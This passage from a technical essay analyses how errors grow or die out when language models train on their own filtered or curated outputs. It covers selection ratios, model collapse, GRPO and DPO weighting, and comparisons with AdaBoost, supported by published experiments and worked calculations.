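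Top-p sampling also tends to filter out rare errors. Sumit and colleagues' loop sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability, so when one token held at least 95% by itself, the model always chose it. This happened at 73% of steps in the first round and 90% after five rounds. An error with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being sampled at such a step could not enter the training data.

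Removing unlikely mistakes can bring large gains. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled one solution from a model for each of about 10,000 programming problems, then finetuned the model on them without checking whether they were correct. After this single round, Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved 55.3% of LiveCodeBench problems on the first try, up from 42.4%. Changing only the original model's sampling temperature raised this to at most 43.5%.

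Their explanation is that code contains many positions where only one continuation is right but unlikely wrong ones keep some probability, and others where several continuations would work. Finetuning on truncated samples removes much of the probability of those wrong continuations at the first kind of position and preserves the choice at the second. The share of hard problems that the model solved within five tries rose from 31.1% to 54.1%, so it had not settled on one solution per problem. The benchmark averages don't show whether the model became more likely to repeat any wrong solutions it already gave often.

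Training on the majority vote is the extreme case, because the model learns only from its most frequent answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a false but popular answer wins the vote, training makes it more popular, and it wins the next vote by a larger margin. The fraction of questions with a false majority rose sharply with difficulty. In *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (2026), training on the majority answer alone improved accuracy at first, but accuracy later fell more than with any other method compared. Training was most stable when the researchers used the correct answers to remove prompts with a false majority.

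Whether such training helps depends on how often the majority is right. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) charted the same data in several styles, so the right answer to a question about it stayed the same. They then finetuned a model on its own most common answer across the styles. Accuracy fell by varying amounts in all five runs, whereas earlier work on natural images had found that this kind of training helped. Their analysis shows that agreement is a good sign of correctness only when a model's wrong answers are scattered, and training for agreement makes them less scattered.

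### Model collapse

Drift and sharpening affect right answers as well as wrong ones. In model collapse, repeated training on generated data narrows a model's range of outputs, erases rare content and eventually lowers its performance. This may remove a rare error, but it may also remove a correct solution that the model finds only occasionally.

Amin and colleagues used plain copying as a baseline. After five rounds, the small model Gemma 2 2B solved 13.9% of its training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, down from 21.0%. With eight tries per problem, it solved 39.3%, down from 62.6%. Ideal copying would cause no decline on average, so the drop probably comes from the details of sampling and training, which Amin and colleagues did not test separately.

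The losses may be uneven across skills. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, estimated how well Llama-3-8B-Instruct had mastered individual skills before and after finetuning on accumulated synthetic data. Skills that were already strong, such as handling money, improved, while some weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling, got worse. The researchers had used an outside model to check the answers, so copied wrong answers are not the obvious explanation. They suggest that a model left to write its own exercises writes too many for skills it is already good at.

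*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that in regression, the prediction of a number, adding more data eventually stops helping if even 1% of the training data is synthetic and differs systematically from real data. In the simplest version of the paper's model, with unlimited data, the remaining error grows with the square of the synthetic share. At 1%, it is one ten-thousandth of what it would be with synthetic data alone. A small systematic error does persist in this model, but it doesn't gain influence out of proportion to its share, as a mislabeled example does in AdaBoost.

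### When each round replaces the labels

Unlike AdaBoost, plain copying generates new labels in every round. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) works out how this affects label noise in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The first model is fit to labels with random errors, and each later model is fit to the previous model's predictions on fresh inputs.

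The models have more features than training examples, so many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and the method picks the set with the smallest coefficients overall. Each new model therefore keeps only the part of the old coefficients that affects predictions on the new inputs. Random noise is spread across all directions and shrinks by a fixed fraction each round. A true pattern shrinks little if it lies in a direction in which the inputs vary a lot.

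Let τ be the number of features divided by the number of examples, minus 1. Let r² be the squared size of the true coefficients, s the variance of the inputs in their direction, and σ² the variance of the label noise. After t rounds of self-training, two errors add up:

- The forgetting error is r²s(1 − (s/(s + τ))^(t+1))², which grows with t.
- The noise error is σ²/(τ(1 + τ)^t), which shrinks with t, plus a smaller term from the random choice of inputs in each round.

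With twice as many features as examples, τ is 1 and the first part of the noise error halves each round. For r² = 1, s = 25 and σ² = 1, the formulas give these values.

| Rounds of self-training | Forgetting error | Noise error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |

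The total error follows a U-shaped curve. It falls by more than 40% after two rounds, but after five it is higher than at the start. By then the noise is nearly gone, and the added error comes from the model forgetting the true pattern.

Wu and colleagues found a similar curve with a neural network that sorts photographs into ten classes. They gave 40% of the first 10,000 training images wrong labels, then trained each new network on fresh images labeled by the previous one. Test error fell from 47.7% to 43.6% after two rounds and rose to 45.0% after four. When 80% of the first labels were wrong, the error fell in all four rounds. The wrong labels did not gain influence in the early rounds in either case, as they would have in AdaBoost.

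This protection applies to random noise. If the first labels contained a systematic error along the strong direction, it would behave exactly like the true pattern under the formulas, losing only 1/26 of its size per round in the worked example. Replacing the labels also helps less if a fixed judge selects them, because a judge that always accepts the same false answer restores the same wrong label every round.

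### Whether extra weight changes the final model

In AdaBoost, each classifier stays in the final vote, so a round that concentrated on a wrong label has a lasting effect. A neural network has only one set of parameters, which later training can overwrite. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that weights on training examples influence a deep network early in training, but the effect fades over further passes if the network can fit all the examples. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) traced this to losses with exponential tails, such as the cross-entropy loss that language models use, and found that the weights mattered again under losses with heavier tails.

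Giving rare examples extra weight can have a large effect early in training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and ten each of two others. With extra weight on the rare digits, the network was learning all four at a similar pace by step 70, whereas without it, the network began to tell the rare digits apart from each other only around step 183. In their simplified mathematical model, both kinds of training eventually reach the same solution. Self-alignment rounds are often short, so weights may matter more there than the results for long training suggest.

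Language models also differ from these classifiers because their training data may contain several answers to one prompt. A model can't give all of them a probability of 1, and cross-entropy loss is lowest when each answer's probability equals its share of the weight. If a prompt has nine right answers and one wrong one, all equally weighted, a fully trained model gives the wrong one 10% of the time. Tripling the wrong answer's weight would raise that to 25%, however long training ran. If a false answer is the only one in the data for its prompt, its weight mainly affects how soon the model learns it.

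### A loop built like boosting

Plain copying doesn't emphasize hard examples as boosting does, but a designer can add that emphasis. Amin and colleagues' procedure adds it at the level of prompts. Each round has four steps.

1. The model draws k answers to every prompt, and a quality check looks for a correct one.
2. If the check finds a correct answer, that answer joins the training data with a weight of 1.
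3. The prompts without a correct answer go to an outside source, the "weak labeler," which returns one answer to each. At least a fraction β of these answers must be right. All of them join the training data unchecked and share a fixed total weight α.
4. The model trains on everything collected so far. The proof assumes that it then gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the weight for its prompt.

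For P prompts and a tolerated error rate ε, the theorem requires the number of rounds T to be at least ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1, with at least (2 ln T + ln P)/β answers per prompt. Then, with probability at least 1 − 1/T, the final model answers a random prompt correctly at least 1 − ε of the time. With 1,000 prompts, a labeler that is right 20% of the time (β = 0.2), and both ε and α at 0.05, the theorem requires 30 rounds and 69 answers per prompt.

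Each round shrinks the number of unsolved prompts by at least a fraction β. The remaining prompts share the weight α, so each one's share grows by a factor of at least 1/(1 − β), much as AdaBoost raises the weight of missed examples. Once the labeler supplies a correct answer to a prompt, the model gives that answer often enough for the quality check to find it again. Every later round then adds another correct copy, and these copies outweigh the labeler's earlier wrong answers.

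The procedure tolerates a lot of label noise, since up to 80% of the labeler's answers in this example are wrong. Unlike AdaBoost, which evaluates a classifier against the given labels, the quality check compares the model's answers with the truth, so a model that contradicts a wrong label passes.

They tested the procedure with Gemma 2 2B on 7,000 problems from GSM8K and 374 Python exercises from MBPP. The labeler was the original model with a fixed budget of attempts, so it could make more attempts at each unsolved problem as the loop solved the others. In one version, it returned its correct answers to a problem, or a random wrong one if it had none. In a noisier version, half of its answers were wrong. To measure the value of focusing on hard problems, they also gave the labeler random problems instead of the unsolved ones. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after five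 rounds, with one try per problem.

| Procedure | GSM8K, training | GSM8K, test | MBPP, training | MBPP, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.0 | 21.9 | 22.7 | 27.4 |
| Plain copying | 13.9 | 15.3 | 22.7 | 19.4 |
| Correct answers only, no labeler | 49.7 | 37.1 | 62.6 | 32.0 |
| Full procedure | 57.4 | 44.6 | 69.0 | 32.8 |
| Full procedure, random problems | 54.2 | 42.0 | 59.9 | 33.4 |
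| Noisier labeler | 54.4 | 43.8 | 65.8 | 31.6 |
| Noisier labeler, random problems | 50.9 | 42.6 | 55.6 | 31.8 |

Keeping only correct answers gives the largest improvement over plain copying. Focusing on unsolved problems adds three to ten percentage points on the training problems. On new problems, it adds one to three points for GSM8K and nothing for MBPP, where Amin and colleagues suspect that the small training set limits generalization. Using the noisier labeler lowers the score on new GSM8K problems by less than one point, so wrong labels do little harm here as long as the quality check is reliable.

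### What a faulty quality check would do

Amin and colleagues leave imperfect quality checks to future work. The consequences below come from working through their algorithm with a faulty check, not from their paper.

Suppose the check rejects every answer to ten of 1,000 prompts, perhaps because their answer keys are wrong. Each round, the loop solves 20% of the other prompts that remain. The ten prompts stay on the labeler's list and make up a growing share of it as the loop solves the others.

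| Rounds completed | Other prompts still unsolved | Share of labeling effort on the ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 1% |
| 10 | 106 | 9% |
| 20 | 11 | 47% |
| 30 | 1 | 89% |

This closely resembles AdaBoost's concentration on mislabeled examples, but it mostly wastes labeling effort. All the labeler's answers in a round share the total weight α. If α is 0.05, the ten prompts receive about 0.02 units of new weight after 20 rounds, while the 979 or so solved prompts receive one unit each. AdaBoost has no such cap, so a single mislabeled email could reach 46% of all the weight in 12 rounds. The protection depends on keeping α small. If a developer gave the labeler's answers a third of each round's training mix, the ten prompts would make up 16% of that mix.

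Wrong answers that the check accepts do more damage, because their prompts permanently leave the labeler's list. The part of the proof that shows the model keeps right answers then also shows that it keeps these wrong ones. With α at 0.05 and β at 0.2, an accepted answer holds at least 98% of its prompt's weight ten rounds after the labeler first supplies it, whether or not it is correct. A real model might still find the right answer by learning from other prompts, but a check that accepts both answers does not favor the right one.

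Even a low rate of false acceptance can leave many prompts with wrong answers. Suppose 20% of the labeler's answers are right and the check always accepts the same 5% of the wrong ones. Then 4% of the labeler's answers are wrong but pass the check. For every 20 prompts that leave the list with a right answer, four leave with a wrong one. If these rates hold and the starting model has no answers of its own that pass the check, one prompt in six ends up with a wrong answer, even though accuracy as measured by the check is almost perfect.

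The outcome is worse if the check's mistakes vary randomly from sample to sample. If a model draws 69 wrong answers to a prompt, a check with a 5% error rate has a 97% chance of accepting at least one, so most prompts would leave the labeler's list in the first round with a wrong answer. The theorem requires many samples so that the check will find a right answer if the model has one, but more samples also give a fallible check more chances to accept a wrong one.

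## How selection makes a rare error grow or die out

Copying without selection leaves an error's expected share of the outputs almost unchanged. A judge changes that share if it accepts the error more or less often than it accepts good outputs. The error's share can therefore grow even when the judge is right about most outputs.

### The selection ratio

Suppose a share p of a model's outputs contain a certain error and a share g are good. The judge accepts the error at rate A and good outputs at rate B, so the accepted outputs contain the two in the proportion pA to gB. If the next model reproduces these frequencies, its odds of the error against a good output are

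new odds = (p/g) × (A/B).

The selection ratio is A/B, where A is the fraction of errors the judge accepts and B is the fraction of good outputs it accepts. If both rates stay the same, t rounds multiply the odds of an error by (A/B)^t. The error grows if the ratio is above 1, dies out if it is below 1, and drifts by chance if it equals 1. A judge that accepts 2% of the errors and 1% of the good outputs doubles the odds every round, even though it rejects 98% of the errors. Finetuning usually moves a model only part of the way toward the accepted outputs, which slows the change but doesn't reverse it.

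### Picking one answer in four

Many loops keep only the best of several answers to a prompt, which can be a very strong form of selection. Suppose the model draws four answers each time and the judge picks one with the error whenever there is one. A good answer is then kept only if all four are good, so the error's share goes from p to 1 − (1 − p)^4. The last column of the table shows the opposite case, where the judge picks a good answer whenever there is one and the error's share starts at 99.9%.

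| Rounds completed | Error the judge always picks | Error the judge always avoids |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| 3 | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 22.6% | 77.4% |
| 5 | 64.1% | 35.9% |
| 6 | 98.3% | 1.7% |

While the favored error is rare, its share nearly quadruples each round, the maximum possible when one answer in four is kept. Starting from a share 100 times smaller would delay its growth by only three or four rounds. Correct answers can grow in the same way, so a good judge can fix a prompt that the model almost always gets wrong, as long as the right answer turns up occasionally. A good judge also removes rare errors almost at once. An error that starts at 0.1% survives the first round only if all four answers contain it, a one-in-a-trillion chance.

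### An error that the judge always accepts

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of good outputs but always accepts one kind of error, such as a plausible reference to a paper that does not exist. The selection ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25, so each round multiplies the odds of this error by 1.25. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000, they reach 1 to 1 after about 31 rounds (ln(1,000)/ln(1.25)).

Such a judge can look good overall. Youden's J, a common measure of a judge's quality, is the rate at which it accepts correct outputs minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts both at the same rate. Suppose that for every 1,000 correct outputs, the model also produces 250 ordinary errors, and the judge accepts 10% of those errors.

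| Rounds completed | All errors | The always-accepted error | J on the current outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.1% | 0.08% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 3.1% | 0.12% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.54% | 0.16% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.24% | 0.19% | −0.02 |
| 10 | 0.92% | 0.92% | −0.20 |
| 20 | 8.0% | 8.0% | −0.20 |
| 31 | 50.2% | 50.2% | −0.20 |

A developer who stopped after three rounds would see the error rate fall from 20% to 0.25%, while the always-accepted error more than doubles. J falls even though the judge never changes, because the ordinary errors disappear and the ones the judge accepts remain. A J measured before training therefore doesn't predict the outcome of a long run.

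The error becomes more common relative to good outputs only because the judge rejects some of the good ones. The judge can accept at most 100% of outputs with the error, so the selection ratio can never exceed 1/B. At that limit, the error would need 135 rounds to become as common as good outputs if the judge accepts 95% of good outputs, and 687 rounds if it accepts 99%. A stricter filter may therefore help errors the judge cannot detect spread faster, if it rejects more good outputs along with the ordinary errors.

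Published loops are often short. Yuan and colleagues, for example, trained on two rounds of self-graded pairs. Over three rounds, a selection ratio of 1.25 would roughly double the rate of a rare error, while the judge that always picks the error whenever it appears among four answers would multiply the rate by 62.

Chance can also remove an error that selection favors before it becomes common. If each round trains on 1,000 accepted outputs and the error starts at 0.1%, it disappears from the data in about 63% of runs with a selection ratio of 1.25, but in only 2% with a ratio of 4.

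These calculations assume that the error competes with good outputs for probability, as it does when a tendency shows up occasionally on many prompts. If the model always answers one question with the same false date, no other answer competes with it. The filter may give that question up to 1.25 times its normal share of the training data, but this does not change how often the question comes up in the next round unless the loop also learns to write its own prompts. The model keeps giving the false date for that question, but the error does not take up a larger share of all outputs.

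### Curation by preference

Most judges have preferences that are less absolute. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyze a loop in which the model draws K outputs and a person picks one to train on. The person picks output x with a probability proportional to exp(r(x)), where r(x) is a score, called the reward, for how much people like it. If the next model fits the picks exactly, the probability of x changes by a growth factor H:

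new p(x) = p(x) × H(x), where H(x) is the average of K·exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + the sum of exp(r) over K − 1 other random outputs).

The growth factor H always lies between 0 and K. For a rare error that scores d points above good outputs that all score the same, H is K·exp(d)/(exp(d) + K − 1). With K = 4, the error grows by a factor of 1.4 per round if its advantage is half a point, 1.9 if it is one point, and 2.8 if it is two points. As K grows, the ratio between the growth factors of two outputs whose scores differ by d approaches a constant selection ratio, exp(d).

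Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r), where r is the judge's score for an output, rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(r). The average therefore keeps rising until all remaining outputs score the same. In the end, only the highest-scoring outputs remain, in the same proportions to one another as at the start. An error that the judge ranks above everything else therefore eventually replaces all other outputs, however small its initial probability, as long as it was above zero.

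They also connect the loop to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With very many choices per pick, t rounds of curation give the same result as one RLHF run with a penalty of strength 1/t, so each further round lowers the effective penalty.

In one set of experiments, an image generator produced 50,000 pictures per round in the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 data set and trained on 2,500 of them, selected using a reward. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane, the generator produced almost nothing but airplanes after ten rounds. In another experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. The class shares still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A rare error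 could become more common in the same way if a judge rewards something correlated with it, such as a confident tone.

### How reference data limits growth

Reference data comes from outside the loop or from the starting model, and the developer mixes it into each round. Let s be the share of curated model outputs in the training mix, q₀ the error's share of the reference data and q its share of the current model's outputs. Since H is at most K,

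new q ≤ (1 − s)q₀ + sKq.

If sK is below 1, repeating this step from q₀ never raises the error's share above q₀(1 − s)/(1 − sK). With four choices and 20% synthetic data, this limit is four times the error's share of the reference data (0.8/0.2 = 4). Ferbach and colleagues' theorem about the whole distribution gives the same factor of four. It limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference data, which measures how much two distributions differ, to at most log 4.

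The table applies this to an error that makes up 0.1% of the reference data and the judge that always picks the error when it appears among four answers.

| Synthetic share of the training mix | Upper limit from the formula | Share at which the error settles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.39% |
| 25% | none | 2.3% |
| 30% | none | 12% |
| 50% | none | 46% |
| 100% | none | 100% |

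The change is abrupt at around 25% synthetic data, where sK reaches 1. Below that share, the reference data dilutes the error faster than the judge can multiply it. If the judge's preference for the error is weaker, the mix can contain more synthetic data before sK reaches 1. For the error with a growth factor of 1.25, a mix with half synthetic data would raise its share from 0.1% to only about 0.13%.

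Reference data that contains the error also limits improvement. The next model's share of the error is at least (1 − s)q₀, so with 20% synthetic data in the mix, even a perfect judge could not lower that share below 0.08%.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, prove that the mixed loop converges, which Ferbach and colleagues did not. The proof requires the same condition, a reference share above (K − 1)/K. They also bound the effect of small mistakes in the reward. With four choices and 80% reference data, mistakes of at most 0.1 points can change the probability of any set of outputs by at most 10 percentage points, however many rounds the loop runs. Without reference data, an arbitrarily small mistake can completely change the final outputs if some outputs score almost as high as the favorite.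 For example, a mistake of 0.02 could put an answer with a reward of 7.99 above one with a reward of 8.00, and repeated selection would then make the lower-reward answer dominate completely.

All these results assume that the judge's preferences stay fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), Wei, Xie and colleagues let users' preferences drift toward whatever the model produces. They trained an image generator only on curated outputs, starting with users who preferred airplanes, and airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% of the pictures in 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. When 90% of the training images were real, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases. A self-rewarding model's judgments also change as it trains, so it may reinforce an early preference in a similar way, though its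 judgments need not drift by the rule the paper assumes for users.

Their experiment was stable with 90% real data, which their theorem doesn't guarantee. At the preference strength they used, the theorem allows only about one synthetic example in ten billion. The experiment shows that much less real data can be enough than the theorem requires, but it doesn't show how much a language model would need.

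### Wrong answers under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes probabilities gradually instead of refitting the model to accepted outputs. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a common form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO draws a group of answers to a prompt and scores each one. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then raises the probability of answers that scored above average and lowers the probability of the rest.

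Let p be the share of wrong answers to a prompt, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the judge's accept-or-reject verdicts. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, the expected change over time is

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)².

Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, their share changes only by chance. Filtering has the same threshold, since the selection ratio A/B is below 1 exactly when J, which equals B − A, is positive. Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J stays positive, noise in the verdicts affects the speed of learning but not its final result.

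Because of the factor p², rare errors grow and shrink more slowly than under filtering. If the judge favors an error, the error takes about ten times as long to double from 0.1% as from 1%, whereas under a constant selection ratio both doublings take the same number of rounds. If a good judge rejects some correct answers, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, much more slowly than the exponential decline under filtering. In groups of eight answers, an error with a share of 0.1% appears in fewer than one group in 100, so most groups provide no direct evidence against it.

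Rad and colleagues tested the threshold with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each solution with a test suite, then changed verdicts at random to set the error rate. The untrained model solved 12.8% of 594 separate problems on the first try. The results below are averages over five runs, measured after two passes over the training problems.

| J | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions accepted | Selection ratio | Problems solved |
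|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 100% | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 30% | 0 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0 | 20.8% |

Training with a judge only slightly worse than chance destroyed nearly all the model's ability. The length limit may have caused part of that collapse, because solutions that exceeded it counted as failures even if they were right. All the judges with a positive J improved the model. Of the two with a J of 0.3, the one that never accepted a wrong solution did better, so J alone does not determine how fast the model improves. The runs were too short to show whether the noisier judges would eventually have matched the perfect one.

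The experiment provides little evidence about errors that a judge systematically favors, because it changed verdicts regardless of what the solutions contained. The mathematics similarly assumes that the judge accepts all wrong answers at the same rate. The invented reference that always passes violates this assumption. In that example, J starts at 0.70 and the error still grows, so some errors can grow even when J is positive at the start of training.

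Even when the judge treats all wrong answers alike and J is positive, the most common wrong answers decline fastest. As the total number of errors falls, the remaining errors spread more evenly over the possible wrong answers, so rare errors make up a larger share of them.

Many training runs add a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Rad and colleagues show that this penalty makes the share of wrong answers settle between 0 and 1. The share settles below the reference model's share if J is positive and above it if J is negative. Like reference data, the penalty limits the damage from a misleading judge but doesn't make the judge's verdicts informative.

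### A proof that self-rewarding recovers from a poor start

A proof by Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) seems to contradict the concern about self-reinforcing errors. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, they conclude that the effect of a self-rewarding model's starting quality decays exponentially with the number of rounds. They see this as protection against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

In the proof, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives it, so the "optimal" answer to a prompt is the model's most likely one, whether or not it is correct. A poor start means a model that spreads its probability thinly over many answers. The theorem concerns how often the final model still has low confidence in its most likely answer, so a model that is completely certain of a false date counts as a success.

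If training fits this reward exactly, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty for change. The selection ratio of an error against a competing answer is the ratio of their old probabilities raised to the power 1/β. At a β of 1, each round has the same effect as plain copying at a temperature of 0.5, and a false answer that starts at 60% against a single right one reaches 96% in three rounds. The theorem requires a β of about 1/√n or less, where n is the number of answer pairs per round. With 10,000 pairs, the exponent would be about 101, and a single round would put nearly all the probability on the answer that was already most likely.

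The claim about forgetting the start is also weaker than it sounds. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the theorem bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favorite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less by

(1/(γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Here T is the number of rounds, and κ₀ is the average over prompts of 1 divided by the starting model's probability for its favorite answer. The constant c is the lowest probability that any model in the run, including the starting model, gives its favorite on any prompt. The constant γ is the smallest gap in log probability between a favorite and its closest competitor, and it also includes the starting model. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as T grows, but κ₀ can never exceed 1/c, so this term is never larger than the one that stays. Going from one round to infinitely many can therefore at most halve the bound.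 If the starting model gives its favorite answer a probability of only 1% on some prompt, c is at most 0.01 for the whole run, even if later models give their favorites much higher probabilities.

The proof also assumes that the set of possible models contains the exact optimum of each training step. Fu and colleagues apply their results to a simplified linear model and leave real language models to future work. They cite the early gains and later plateau in Yuan and colleagues' experiment as consistent with the theorem, but that experiment tests a different reward. Its model graded answers against written criteria, and those grades can disagree with the model's own probabilities.

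### When someone corrupts the selection

A judge's mistakes can also be deliberate. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, extend Ferbach and colleagues' model to a platform where malicious users with their own reward make a fraction φ of the picks. When users pick from many outputs at a time, an output's growth factor is the weighted average of its factors from honest and malicious users, with weights 1 − φ and φ. The model still improves for honest users if the two groups' rewards have positive covariance, meaning that outputs one group likes tend to appeal to the other, but improvement is no longer certain if the covariance is negative.

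Wei and Zhang ran experiments on CIFAR-10 with users who preferred the ten classes in a fixed order. When they reversed 20% of the preference labels, chosen to do the most harm, the generator produced mainly the three least popular classes. When they reversed 20% at random, it still produced a reasonable share of the two most popular classes, though results varied considerably between runs. Adding real images moved the generator toward the mix of classes in the real data, but not toward what users preferred.

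A minority of malicious users can make a rare error spread even if every honest user rejects it. If malicious users always pick the error when they see it and honest users avoid it whenever they can, its growth factor while rare is about φK, where φ is the share of picks made by malicious users and K is the number of choices. With 20% malicious picks and four choices, the factor is 0.8 and the error dies out. With ten choices, the factor is 2, so the error doubles each round at first and settles at about 17% of outputs. Offering more choices helps honest users find good outputs, but it also helps malicious users find rare errors.

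### How this differs from AdaBoost

AdaBoost and selection both multiply weights, so rarity only modestly delays an error's growth in either. In each round, AdaBoost multiplies the weight of a missed example relative to a correctly classified one by (1 − e)/e, where e is the weighted error. This factor is 2.3 when e is 0.3. Selection with a ratio of 1.25 is as fast as AdaBoost at an e of 0.44, and selection by a judge that always picks the error from four answers is faster than AdaBoost at an e of 0.3. Rad and colleagues show that, with a penalty for moving away from the current model, their update multiplies each answer's probability by exp(ηA), where A is the answer's average normalized score, much like the factors exp(a) and exp(−a) in AdaBoost.

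AdaBoost raises an example's weight when the classifier disagrees with its label, while selection raises it when the judge approves of the example, regardless of what the model has learned. An error that the judge recognizes therefore loses weight from the first round, when a mislabeled example in AdaBoost would be gaining it.

AdaBoost also reduces the weight of a mislabeled example once the classifiers have learned its label, whereas selection by a fixed judge keeps multiplying the odds of a favored error by the same factor each round. The always-accepted error becomes as common as good outputs after 31 rounds and makes up 88% of all outputs after 40.

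## Preference training and other methods that favor what the model gets wrong

Like AdaBoost, some methods of training language models give more weight to examples whose labels the model contradicts. Of these, direct preference optimization (DPO), which Yuan and colleagues used in their self-rewarding loop, is the most similar to boosting.

### The weight that DPO shares with LogitBoost

In DPO, a pair's label records which answer the judge preferred. Training compares the current model with a reference model, usually the one that the run started from. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the margin is

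m = β × [ln(p(w)/q(w)) − ln(p(l)/q(l))],

where p is the current model's probability, q is the reference model's, and β controls how strongly training holds the model near the reference. The margin is positive if training has moved the model toward the judge's choice and negative if it has moved the model away. The loss is

−ln σ(m) = ln(1 + exp(−m)), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)).

Each training step raises the log probability of w and lowers that of l in proportion to the weight σ(−m). This weight is 0.5 when the margin m is zero, and it approaches 1 as m falls and 0 as m rises.

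LogitBoost uses the same logistic loss as DPO, and Freund gives its weight as 1/(1 + exp(m)), which equals σ(−m). This match is part of a wider pattern described in *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024). The paper treats each preference pair as an example in a two-class problem, so that a convex classification loss becomes a method of preference training. The logistic loss gives DPO, and the hinge and squared losses give two other published methods. AdaBoost's exponential loss would also give a method, but the paper lists no existing one that uses it.

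Suppose the model has learned to prefer good answers, and the judge has swapped the labels of one pair. Under DPO, a clean pair at a margin of +3 has a weight of 0.05, and the flipped pair, at −3, has a weight of 0.95, about 20 times as much. Under AdaBoost's exponential loss, the weights would be 0.05 and 20, so the flipped pair would count about 400 times as much. If one pair in 1,000 is flipped and all the margins have this size, the flipped pair has 2% of the total weight under DPO and 29% under the exponential loss.

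In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn that this weighting can amplify noise. DPO pushes the model harder toward a label when the model contradicts it, even though the label may be wrong.

### How far the weights separate in practice

A margin of 3 is large. At β = 0.1, which Liang and colleagues found best for dialogue, the odds between the two answers must change by a factor of about ten trillion to produce it. Smaller changes give much smaller ratios.

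| Change in the odds between the answers | Margin | Flipped-to-clean weight ratio, DPO | Same ratio, exponential loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.23 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 times | 0.69 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 million times | 1.4 | 4.0 | 16 |
| 10 trillion times | 3.0 | 20 | 400 |

Long answers can reach the last row because small changes at each token add up. A shift of 0.1 in log probability per token is enough over 300 tokens. But measured ratios can be far lower. *Can Molecular Foundation Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) applied a loss of this form to chemistry models at β = 0.1, and misordered pairs received only 15% to 32% more weight than correctly ordered ones.

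At the start of training the current model and the reference are the same, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Differences between pairs can be slow to appear. *PORT* (2026) split 128 pairs into halves by how clearly a separate score distinguished the two answers, then tracked their DPO losses over 30 training steps. The two halves had nearly identical losses throughout, even though a reward model agreed with the true order on 82.8% of the clearer half and 59.4% of the other.

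In a longer run, Liang and colleagues randomly flipped some labels on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, trained Llama-2-7B on the pairs, and checked which had the largest losses. Because a pair's weight equals 1 − exp(−loss), these pairs also had the largest weights. Under DPO, about 34% of the top fifth were flipped pairs, compared with 60% under the researchers' own noise-tolerant loss. The experiments used flip rates of 20% and 40%, so even if the 34% comes from the lower rate, DPO's top fifth contained only 1.7 times as many flipped pairs as a random fifth would. In Dietterich's AdaBoost experiment, by contrast, the mislabeled 20% of examples held half of all the weight.

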